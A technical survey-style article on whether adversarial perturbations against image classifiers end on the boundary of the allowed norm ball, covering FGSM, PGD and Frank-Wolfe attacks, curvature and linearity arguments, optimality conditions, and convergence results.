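# Whether adversarial perturbations lie on the boundary of the allowed norm ball, and what this shows about the geometry of attacks

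## Perturbation budgets, gradient attacks and ways to measure closeness to the boundary

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. Most work on these perturbations concerns neural networks that classify images. The attacker takes a photograph that the network labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, which makes the network assign it to another class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to the image classifier GoogLeNet by shifting the input values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

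### The fixed-budget problem

The size of the change needs a cap. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which would fool any classifier. With a cap in place, the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem. Write x for the input, a list of d numbers, y for its correct label, and δ for the perturbation. The attacker wants to

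maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The perturbation budget, or ε-ball, is the set of all δ with norm at most ε. Its surface, where the norm equals ε, is the norm boundary. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, calls methods for this problem fixed-budget attacks. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

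The shape of the ball depends on the norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. For an image with two pixels and ε = 1, the L∞ ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1), the L2 ball is a disc of radius 1, and the L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The perturbation δ = (0.6, 0.8) has an L2 norm of 1, so it lies on the boundary of the disc. It is inside the square because its L∞ norm is 0.8, and outside the diamond because its L1 norm is 1.4. A claim that a perturbation lies on the boundary therefore has to specify the norm.

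L1 attacks tend to put large changes on a few pixels, while L∞ attacks spread small changes over nearly all of them. The corners of the ball matter a great deal in the L∞ case. In d dimensions, the ball has 2^d corners, or vertices, which are the points where every coordinate of δ is +ε or −ε.

### FGSM, PGD and the Frank-Wolfe attack

Nobody can solve the fixed-budget problem exactly for a large network, so attackers follow the gradient, the list of d slopes that give the change in the loss as each input value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, reads the gradient once, at the clean input, and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

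δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The FGSM step is the best possible choice if the loss is linear in the input, for reasons given in the next section. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. FGSM moves every coordinate with a non-zero slope to +ε or −ε whatever the network is like, so the perturbation's position at a vertex is not evidence about the loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) lists the fixed step among the method's limitations because it leaves most of the ball unexplored.

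Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and reads the gradient afresh at each one. (In this setting it climbs the loss, despite the name.) For the L∞ and L2 norms the updates are

L∞: δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

L2: δ ← P(δ + α · ∇L(x + δ, y) / ‖∇L(x + δ, y)‖₂)

where α is the step size and P is projection, which replaces a point outside the ball by the nearest point of the ball and leaves a point inside it alone. *Prior Convictions* (2018) writes the same rule for a general norm. The L∞ version departs from textbook gradient ascent, which would add a multiple of the gradient itself. Taking the sign gives every pixel the same stride, including pixels on which the loss hardly depends. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the scale where pixels run from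 0 to 255. A coordinate that stands at 7 and has a positive slope moves to 9, and projection returns it to 8.

The Frank-Wolfe attack does without projection. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it because PGD tends to end on or near the norm boundary, which they regarded as needless distortion of the image. Each step first finds the point v of the ball that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear with its current gradient. It then averages that point with the current perturbation:

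δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

An average of two points in a ball is also in the ball, so no projection is needed. The point v always lies on the norm boundary, and *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists simple formulas for it in all three norms. Projection has a simple formula only for L2 and L∞. For L1, it subtracts the same amount λ from the absolute value of every coordinate, stopping at zero, and the attacker has to find the right λ. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) does this by bisection. The table shows both operations, with g for the gradient.

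| Norm | Projection of a point outside the ball | Where (1.5, 0.5) lands if ε = 1 | Frank-Wolfe point v |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | cut each coordinate off at ±ε | (1, 0.5) | ε · sign(g), a vertex |
| L2 | shorten the whole vector to length ε | (0.95, 0.32) | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ |
| L1 | shrink every coordinate by λ, stopping at zero | (1, 0) | ±ε in the coordinate with the steepest slope, zero elsewhere |

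All three projections lie on the norm boundary, as the projection of an outside point always does. In the L∞ case, the second coordinate stays at 0.5, so the projected point lies on an edge of the square rather than at a vertex.

The Frank-Wolfe weight at step k is usually γ = 2/(k + 2), counting from zero, which gives 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. Because the first weight is 1, the first L∞ step is FGSM. Suppose that in the two-pixel example the first gradient has signs (+, +), so the attack moves to (1, 1). If the next gradient has signs (+, −), the weighted average is (1, −1/3), which is still on an edge of the square. If both signs flip, the average is (−1/3, −1/3), well inside the square. An L∞ Frank-Wolfe attack on this schedule stays on the norm boundary as long as at least one coordinate keeps the same gradient sign at every step. Under L2, any change in the gradient's direction moves the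 perturbation off the boundary, because an average of two different points on a sphere lies strictly inside it.

Adversarial training uses these attacks for defence. The engineer perturbs each training input to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input, so that training minimises the worst loss the attack can find in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM as the attack, and Mądry and colleagues used PGD. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained only on clean data is called a standard model.

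### The norm boundary and the decision boundary

In this literature, "boundary" can mean two different surfaces. The norm boundary is the edge of the set of perturbations the attacker is allowed, so it depends on the norm and ε but not on the network. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's predicted class changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines the local robust radius of an input as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If this radius is below ε, the decision boundary passes through the norm ball, but if it is above ε, the whole ball lies on one side of the decision boundary and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

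Suppose the loss of a two-pixel classifier rises with both coordinates of the perturbation δ, and its prediction changes where δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.2. The smallest L∞ perturbation that reaches this line is (0.6, 0.6), so the robust radius is 0.6. FGSM with ε = 1 crosses the line and ends at the vertex (1, 1). If the line is instead δ₁ + δ₂ = 2.4, the robust radius is 1.2 and no point in the allowed square changes the prediction, but FGSM still ends at (1, 1). Both attacks use the whole budget and only the first succeeds, so a perturbation's closeness to the norm boundary does not show whether it changes the prediction.

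### Three measures of closeness

The norm ratio is the norm of δ divided by ε. It applies to any norm, runs from 0 to 1, and equals 1 on the norm boundary.

For L∞ attacks there are two finer measures. A coordinate is saturated if it sits at +ε or −ε, and the share of saturated coordinates is their number divided by d. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, looked at perturbations in this way when they plotted the distribution of the coordinate values that PGD produces. The distortion ratio, which Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, define, is

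‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d).

The denominator is the L2 norm of a vertex, the longest vector in the L∞ ball, so the ratio equals 1 only at a vertex.

Take δ = (ε, 0.2ε, −ε, 0). Its largest coordinate has size ε, so the L∞ norm ratio is 1. Two of its four coordinates are saturated. Its L2 norm is ε√(1 + 0.04 + 1), or about 1.43ε, and dividing by ε√4 = 2ε gives a distortion ratio of 0.71. Here it is next to three other vectors:

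| δ | Norm ratio (L∞) | Share saturated | Distortion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, 0.2ε, −ε, 0) | 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| (ε, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 25% | 0.50 |
| (0.9ε, −0.9ε, 0.9ε, 0.9ε) | 0.9 | 0% | 0.90 |
| (ε, −ε, −ε, ε) | 1 | 100% | 1 |

A perturbation needs only one saturated coordinate to have a norm ratio of 1. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, a perturbation that saturates one and leaves the rest at zero has a saturated share of 0.03% and a distortion ratio of 0.018. Reaching the L∞ boundary is therefore a much weaker finding than reaching a vertex. When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, the L∞ norm was nearly maximal for both standard and robust models, but the distortion ratio was clearly lower for the standard ones.

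The third vector in the table shows the opposite case, with a high distortion ratio and no saturated coordinates. In general, the distortion ratio is at least the square root of the saturated share and at most the norm ratio. A distortion ratio near 1 means that most coordinates are large, though they may all be slightly below the cap.

Pixel limits complicate all of this. Image values usually run from 0 to 1, and x + δ has to stay in that range, so the attack also clips the image itself. In the notation of Shirian and colleagues, with ε as the cap on each coordinate, the real limits for coordinate i are

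max(−ε, −xᵢ) ≤ δᵢ ≤ min(ε, 1 − xᵢ).

A pixel at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, even if ε is 8/255 (about 0.031), because pixel values cannot exceed 1. The effect is large on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1. A black pixel cannot get any darker, so if darkening it would raise the loss, the perturbation at that pixel stays at zero. A plain count of values at ±ε records that coordinate as unsaturated, although it is already at its limit. The images alone can therefore produce a low saturated share or distortion ratio, so a careful measurement compares each coordinate with its own limits.

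### The question

PGD perturbations usually end on or near the norm boundary, and researchers explain this in different ways. Moon and colleagues reason that if the loss is close to linear, its maximum over an L∞ ball is at a vertex, and they found that PGD run to convergence on a robust CIFAR-10 model did end mostly at vertices. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the algorithm, since PGD steps outside the ball and projection then returns the perturbation to the surface. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) saw PGD fall into repeating cycles on the surface of the L∞ ball but never in its interior. They suspect this happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

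These explanations could all be true together, but they support different conclusions. If the loss is responsible, a perturbation at a vertex carries information about how the network's gradient behaves across the ball. If projection is responsible, PGD would end on the surface for a wide range of loss functions, and an attack without projection should often end somewhere else. If dimension alone is enough, even a point drawn at random from the ball would lie near the surface.

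## Why a loss with small curvature is highest on the boundary

### Linear losses

Suppose the loss is exactly linear around the clean input. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the loss gradient at the clean input. From any point inside the ball, the attacker can increase the loss by moving a little further along g, so the highest loss is on the boundary, whichever norm defines the ball.

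Hölder's inequality bounds g·δ above by ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Zhao uses this to prove that the largest gain over the Lp ball is ε‖g‖_q. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, so L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. The maximisers are the Frank-Wolfe points v from the previous section.

| Norm of the ball | Point of highest loss | Gain | Example: g = (3, −4), ε = 1 |
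|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.6, −0.8), gain 5 |
| L∞ | ε · sign(g), a vertex | ε‖g‖₁ | (1, −1), gain 7 |
| L1 | ±ε in the steepest coordinate | ε‖g‖∞ | (0, −1), gain 4 |

The L∞ gain adds up the slopes of all the pixels, so it can be large even when each slope is small. If the loss at a CIFAR-10 image has a slope of 0.01 in each of the 3,072 coordinates and ε is 8/255, each coordinate adds only about 0.0003 to the loss, but together they add 0.96. Changing a coordinate with zero slope adds nothing, so the vertex then shares the maximum with other points on the same face of the ball.

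PGD applies this result at the scale of a single step. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes PGD's steps as gradients normalised through the dual norm. For L2 and L∞, each step is therefore the move of size α that most increases the linear approximation of the loss at the current point.

Moon and colleagues treat the L∞ case as a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The attacker maximises g·δ subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate. A linear program over a bounded region always has a solution at a corner, which here is a vertex of the ball. On this view, FGSM solves one linear program and PGD works on a new one at each step, though with a small step size it goes only part of the way to each solution. Moon and colleagues used the argument to justify searching only the vertices when the attacker can query the loss but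 cannot see its gradient. The argument still holds when pixel values are limited, because the allowed region is still a box.

### Curved losses

Real losses curve, so the gradient changes as the attacker moves. Suppose the gradient is M-Lipschitz on the L2 ball, meaning that between any two points of the ball it changes by at most M times the distance between them. No point is further than ε from the centre, so the length of the gradient anywhere in the ball is at least

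‖g‖ − Mε.

If ‖g‖ is greater than Mε, the gradient is not zero anywhere in the ball. The gradient would be zero at a maximum in the interior, so there is no maximum there. A continuous loss on a closed ball must have a maximum somewhere, so the maximum is on the boundary.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use the same lower bound for a stronger result. If Mε is less than half of ‖g‖, only one point δ of the ball satisfies

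δ = ε∇L(x + δ)/‖∇L(x + δ)‖,

and the attacker can find it by computing the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting point. With Mε at a quarter of ‖g‖, each round cuts the distance to the solution to a third or less. For wide two-layer networks with random weights and a small enough ε, Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, prove that the gradient very probably does not vanish in the ball and that PGD ends on the sphere.

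These conditions depend on the size of the curvature relative to the gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both M and ‖g‖ by ten, so it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold. A small gradient at the clean input therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss is nearly flat across the ball. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if the curvature is large, the slope can grow quickly at neighbouring points.

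Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient of such a network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite M exists. But a weaker condition is enough. If the gradient g′ at every point of the ball differs from g by less than ‖g‖, then g·g′ is positive everywhere, and the attacker can raise the loss from any interior point by moving along the original gradient g. This condition is sufficient for every norm, but it is harder to satisfy in an L∞ ball than in an L2 ball of the same radius, because the vertices lie at an L2 distance of ε√d from the centre. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, that distance is 1.74, about 55 times ε, so the gradient can change more within the ball.

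A quadratic loss shows where the limit lies. Let the change in the loss be

g·δ − (κ/2)‖δ‖²,

with the L2 norm and κ > 0. The gradient is g − κδ, which vanishes at δ = g/κ, so the peak is at distance ‖g‖/κ from the clean input. Here M equals κ. With ‖g‖ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the maximiser stays on the norm boundary until κ exceeds 4:

| κ | Distance to the peak | Norm ratio of the best allowed δ | Gain in loss |
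|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no peak | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With κ = 3.9, the maximiser is still on the boundary, although the length of the gradient has fallen from 2 to 0.05 at that point. A maximiser with a norm ratio of 1 therefore rules out very strong downward curvature, but the loss can still be far from linear.

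In an L∞ ball, maximising the same loss splits into a separate problem for each coordinate, and the best δᵢ is gᵢ/κ, clipped to ±ε. For example, if g = (2, 0.3), κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the maximiser is (0.5, 0.3), which is on the boundary but not at a vertex. The maximiser is at a vertex only if every slope gᵢ is at least κε in size, so as κε increases, the coordinates with the smallest slopes are the first to move away from ±ε.

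If the loss is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, it has a maximum on the boundary however strongly it curves. Every interior point lies on a line segment between two boundary points, and a convex function on a segment never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. In an L∞ ball, applying the same reasoning to one coordinate at a time shows that there is a maximum at a vertex. Mehouachi and Jabari start by assuming convexity instead of the usual linearity.

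It is also possible to bound the norm ratio without any assumption about gradients inside the ball. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the departure from linearity by γ, the largest gap anywhere in the ball between the loss and its linear approximation. Write ‖g‖* for the dual norm of g. At the point that is best for the linear approximation, the true gain is at least ε‖g‖* − γ. At the true maximiser δ* it is at most ‖δ*‖‖g‖* + γ. The second number cannot be smaller than the first, so

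‖δ*‖/ε ≥ 1 − 2γ/(ε‖g‖*).

If γ is 5% of the linear gain, the norm ratio of the maximiser is at least 0.9. The same paper proves that for squared error and cross-entropy, a small γ also forces the gradient to be small if a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. A low γ alone is therefore weak evidence of where the maximum is, and γ has to be compared with the linear gain.

These results concern only the perturbation with the highest loss. Other successful perturbations can lie inside the ball. In the quadratic example with κ = 2, suppose the prediction changes once the loss has risen by 0.3. An attacker moving along g reaches that level at a distance of 0.16, about a third of the budget. Every perturbation along g from 0.16 to 0.5 succeeds, but only the one at 0.5 maximises the loss.

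### Optimality conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe what the gradient must look like at a constrained maximum. On the L2 sphere they require

∇L(x + δ) = λδ, with λ ≥ 0,

so the gradient is parallel to δ and, unless it is zero, points outward. If part of it were at right angles to δ, the attacker could raise the loss by sliding along the sphere. If it pointed inward, moving back into the ball would raise the loss.

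In the L∞ ball, the conditions apply to each coordinate separately. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives them with one multiplier per coordinate, which is zero whenever the perturbation in that coordinate is smaller in magnitude than the cap.

| Position of δᵢ | Slope of the loss in coordinate i |
|---|---|
| +ε | zero or positive |
| −ε | zero or negative |
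| strictly between | exactly zero |

The last row implies that if an attack ends with a fifth of its coordinates strictly between the caps, and pixel limits are not holding them there, then either the loss has zero slope in all those coordinates or the attack has not reached a maximum. The maximiser (0.5, 0.3) from the quadratic example meets this condition, because the gradient there is (1.5, 0), which is positive in the saturated coordinate and zero in the other.

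Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turn the conditions into a single number,

c(δ) = ε‖∇L(x + δ)‖₁ − δ·∇L(x + δ).

The quantity c is how much the loss could still increase within the ball if it were linear with its current gradient. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every coordinate meets its condition in the table. At (0.5, 0) in the same example, the gradient is (1.5, 0.3) and c is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, because the second coordinate can still move.

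Wang and colleagues attacked an eight-layer robust model on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD and sorted the perturbations into 20 groups by c. Groups with lower c had higher loss and lower accuracy. When they followed 20 individual attacks, c fell steadily towards zero, while the loss levelled off at very different values for different images. This is consistent with the attack approaching a first-order optimum. But a low c does not prove that the attack has found the highest loss, because c can also be zero at a saddle point or a low local maximum, and it is small wherever the gradient is small, including at a clean image that the network classifies with great confidence.

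### The choice of loss

Even when the network is nearly linear, the loss can still curve, because it is a curved function of the network's outputs. These are the logits z, one raw score per class, which softmax turns into probabilities p. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* gives its gradient with respect to the logits as p − y, where y is now a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to the pixels is Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels.

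An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct label. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of a label the attacker chooses, which is the same as raising that label's log-probability. For a network with two classes, both objectives depend only on the margin, which is the correct label's logit minus the other label's logit. The table shows how fast each objective rises as the margin falls.

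| Margin | State of the prediction | Untargeted objective | Targeted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | confidently correct | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 0 | undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −10 | confidently wrong | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The untargeted loss keeps rising at close to its maximum rate after the prediction has changed, so an attacker who continues has a reason to use the rest of the perturbation budget. The targeted objective flattens once the model assigns the target class a probability near 1.

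The loss can be highest on the boundary of the ball even when a small gradient at the clean input makes the Lipschitz condition fail. For example, suppose a single pixel is perturbed by δ, the margin is 10 − 20δ, and ε = 1. The untargeted loss has a slope of 0.0009 at the clean input, and its largest second derivative, near the decision boundary, is 100. The condition ‖g‖ > Mε therefore fails by a factor of about 100,000, but the loss still rises until δ = 1 because it is convex. The small slope need not slow PGD either, since PGD normalises its steps, though rounding errors may corrupt the direction if the gradient is small enough.

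With three or more classes, a targeted objective can have its maximum inside the ball even if every logit is linear. Suppose a classifier sorts images by brightness t into dark, grey and bright, with logits −4t, 1 and 4t. A dark image has t = −1, and the attacker may change t by up to 2. The probability of "grey" peaks at 58% when t = 0, so the best targeted attack uses half the budget. If the attacker uses the full budget to raise t to 1, the classifier labels the image "bright" and the targeted attack fails. The untargeted loss, by contrast, increases with t over the whole allowed range.

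The underlying difference is one of sign. For a smooth network, the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels (the Hessian) splits into two terms:

JᵀHJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ.

H is the Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. Because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, the first term, called the Gauss–Newton term, can only curve the loss upward. The second term is the curvature of the logits, weighted by the errors pₖ − yₖ. A targeted attack maximises the negative of a cross-entropy, which flips the sign of the first term, so that term curves the objective downward.

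Even if the loss gradient with respect to the logits persists, the gradient with respect to the pixels can become small, because J, the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels, can shrink. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares two robust Swin Transformer image classifiers. The adversarially trained one has mostly large loss gradients on the clean images it misclassifies, as the formula p − y would suggest. The other, which was trained with a penalty on large gradients on clean images, has small gradients on many of the images it misclassifies.

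### How linear networks are at the scale of attacks

Researchers disagree about whether real networks are linear enough for these arguments. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes both sides. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are locally linear, and the success of FGSM, which needs only one gradient, supports them. But multi-step attacks succeed more often than FGSM, which could not happen if standard models were linear across the ball.

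Part of the disagreement is about scale. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a tiny region around an input, where no unit switches on or off, and highly non-linear over long distances. Attacks depend on the scale in between, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Earlier work proved that random networks are almost linear at this scale. Melamed and colleagues cite that work and extend the result to trained two-layer networks with smooth activations, for data in a low-dimensional subspace and perturbations perpendicular to that subspace.

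They also measured two robust models, one for ImageNet (large photographs, with ε = 4/255) and one for CIFAR-100 (small ones in 100 classes, with ε = 8/255). Starting from each test image, they moved in 100 equal steps through the L∞ ball and recorded

‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖/‖∇N(x)‖,

where N is the network's output and v the displacement so far. This is the relative change that has to stay below 1 in the weaker condition above, except that it concerns the output rather than the loss. In random directions it was very small. Along the gradient it was larger, since small deviations accumulated, and it varied a good deal between images. The average was nearly the same for both models, although the ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many coordinates, and Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign of near-linearity in adversarial directions too. The inference is rather weak. Their definition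 asks for a ratio that tends to zero as the dimension grows, and a comparison of two different networks cannot establish a trend. They also noticed that the network looked less linear on an image that was hard to attack.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that the loss of standard models curves strongly in certain directions, and that adversarial training makes it much closer to linear. 20-step PGD was far more effective than FGSM on the standard models, but on the robust models FGSM did nearly as well as multi-step attacks. The linear argument that the loss is highest at a vertex therefore applies best to robust models, and a saturated perturbation of a standard model needs another explanation, such as convexity or projection.

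Linearity also seems to break down soonest in the directions that attackers favour. *Neural Expansion* (2026) tested small fully connected networks on 50 MNIST images, measuring how far an input can move before the cosine similarity between the linear approximation and the true output falls below 0.95. After training, the approximation held up to a distance of about 1.2 in the directions to which the output was least sensitive, but only about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions. A vertex of the L∞ ball with ε = 0.25, the budget Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST, is at a distance of 7 from its centre.

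The boundary result could still hold where the loss is not linear if the loss is convex, and there is some evidence that it is. Mehouachi and Jabari plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 training images in the directions of most extreme curvature. They report that it becomes locally convex within a few epochs (passes through the training data), as the errors pₖ − yₖ shrink and the Gauss–Newton term dominates. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also finds the second term of the Hessian negligible in input space, in an analysis of squared error. Both arguments are most convincing near a training image that the network classifies correctly. A successful attack makes the errors large, so the curvature of the logits matters again in the part of the ball where the attack ends.

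Measurements at decision boundaries suggest that the loss is not exactly convex all the way out to them. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, computed the curvature of the decision boundary near CIFAR-10 test images for ResNet-type networks. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the clean image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made it flatter, and the curvature was larger in adversarial directions than in random ones. They did not measure the loss, but with two classes the decision boundary is the surface on which the cross-entropy equals log 2. If the loss were convex, the region below that value would also be convex, and its surface could not curve both ways. However, a saddle-shaped loss can still be highest on the boundary of the norm ball.

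## How an attack moves after it reaches the boundary

### Sliding along the L2 sphere

An L2 attack usually keeps moving after it reaches the norm boundary. Unless the gradient is exactly parallel to δ, the loss still rises in some direction along the sphere, and PGD moves in that direction even though its formula contains no step along the surface. The gradient at a point on the sphere has a radial component, which runs along δ, and a tangential component at right angles to it, which lies in the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the sphere at δ.

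In a two-pixel example with ε = 1, an attack has reached δ = (1, 0), where the gradient has the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The radial component of this direction is 0.6 and the tangential component is 0.8. A step of size 0.1 leads to (1.06, 0.08), which has length 1.063 and lies outside the ball. Projection divides both coordinates by 1.063 and gives (0.997, 0.075). Taking only the tangential part of the step would lead to (1, 0.08), which is 0.0055 from the projected point, or about a twentieth of the step size.

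The general case works the same way. Write u for the unit direction of the gradient, r for its radial component, and t for its tangential component as a vector. The step adds αr to the length along δ and moves the point sideways by αt. Projection then rescales the result to length ε, which removes the radial gain and shrinks the sideways movement by a factor of about 1 + αr/ε. What is left is

P(δ + αu) = δ + αt + an error of order α²/ε.

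The error depends on the square of the step size, so it quickly becomes negligible as the step shrinks. In the example, a step of 0.01 reduces it to 0.00006.

Sliding turns δ towards the gradient. If the loss were linear, so that the gradient stayed at (0.6, 0.8) everywhere, steps of 0.1 from (1, 0) would give:

| Steps along the surface | Angle between δ and the gradient | Share of the largest possible gain |
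|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53° | 60% |
| 10 | 22° | 93% |
| 20 | 8° | 99% |

The norm ratio is 1 in every row, so it gives no sign of how far the attack still has to go.

This holds only if the step leaves the ball. Suppose the gradient at (1, 0) points inward, with direction (−0.6, 0.8). A step of the same length then leads to (0.94, 0.08), which has length 0.943, so projection doesn't change it. The attack is now inside the ball, and the tangential step to (1, 0.08) is a poor approximation. Its error is 0.06, more than half the step length, and shrinks only in proportion to α.

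Deng and colleagues show that the distance between P(δ + αu) and δ + αt is at most 4α²/ε. They state this bound for every unit vector u, but the inward example violates it, with an error of 0.06 against a bound of 0.04. For a step straight towards the centre, t is zero and the error is the whole step α, which exceeds the bound whenever α is less than ε/4. The proof in their appendix uses a lemma about two points on the sphere, so it is valid only if the projected point is also on the sphere. This is true exactly when u·δ ≥ −α/2, which allows a gradient that points very slightly inward. Omitting this condition does not seem to harm their main theorem, because that theorem's proof applies the bound to steps that start and end on the sphere and deals with steps into the interior separately.

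### Optimising on the sphere itself

An attacker could also optimize on the sphere from the start instead of projecting onto it from outside. Li, Balasubramanian and Ma (2021) describe the general method for smooth surfaces in *Stochastic Zeroth-order Riemannian Derivative Estimation and Optimization*. The algorithm projects the ordinary gradient onto the tangent plane to get the Riemannian gradient, takes a step along it, and then applies a retraction, a map from the tangent plane back to the surface. On a sphere, rescaling to length ε works as a retraction. From (1, 0), with the outward gradient above, this method reaches (0.997, 0.080), very close to PGD's (0.997, 0.075).

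With the inward gradient, PGD moves into the ball, but the Riemannian step ends at the same point as before because the tangential component is the same. Staying on the sphere can weaken an attack. In the earlier quadratic example with κ = 8, the peak is halfway to the boundary and has a gain of 0.25, while the best point on the sphere has a gain of zero. An attack confined to the sphere would therefore have a norm ratio of 1 but do no better than the clean image.

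Li and colleagues designed their method for attackers who can query the loss but cannot see its gradient. It estimates the Riemannian gradient by moving in random tangent directions and comparing losses. The number of queries it needs grows with the dimension of the surface, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. They want the attacked image to stay on the set of natural images, which may have far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The norm sphere for a CIFAR-10 image, by contrast, has 3,071 dimensions out of 3,072, so the method would save almost no queries there.

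### A convergence theorem for wide random networks

Whether the sliding ends at a maximum is a harder question, since an attack could stall at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions along the surface and falls in others. Deng and colleagues answer it for one kind of network. It has a single hidden layer of m units and the output

f(x + δ) = Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·(x + δ)), with σ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

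The function σ is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The weights are untrained. Each wᵣ is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate, and each aᵣ is +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The loss is the squared error (y − f)², and the perturbation is limited to an L2 ball. The attack starts at a random point inside the ball. At each step it adds α times the unnormalised gradient, then projects the result onto the ball.

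The theorem requires the number of hidden units, m, to be at least of order d^(5/2), where d is the input dimension. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that would be about 17 million hidden units if the unstated constant were 1. The budget ε must be below a threshold of order 1/(log m)², and the step size α must be below a threshold that also shrinks with ε². Then, with high probability, the attack takes on the order of 1/α² steps to reach a point on the sphere whose distance from a local maximum is of order √α. If the attacker then reduces the step size suitably, the attack converges to the maximum.

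The proof first uses the fact that the gradient does not vanish in the interior, so every step that lands there raises the loss by at least order α. Because the loss is bounded, only a limited number of steps can land there. On the sphere, a step raises the loss by at least order α² as long as the tangential component has length √α or more. Dividing the bounded total gain by α² gives the number of steps in the theorem.

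Saddle points drop out because of the sphere's own curvature. At a critical point of the sphere, the gradient is parallel to δ, as the KKT conditions require of a maximum. Suppose it points outward and has length G. Moving a short distance s along the sphere takes the attacker below the tangent plane by s²/(2ε), which costs Gs²/(2ε) in loss. If M bounds the curvature of the loss, bending can win back at most Ms²/2. The attacker therefore loses in every direction if

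G > Mε,

and the point is a strict local maximum. If the gradient points inward, the same calculation with the sign reversed makes the point a strict local minimum on the sphere. This is the condition that rules out a maximum in the interior, ‖g‖ > Mε, applied at the critical point. A small enough ε always satisfies it when the gradient stays away from zero.

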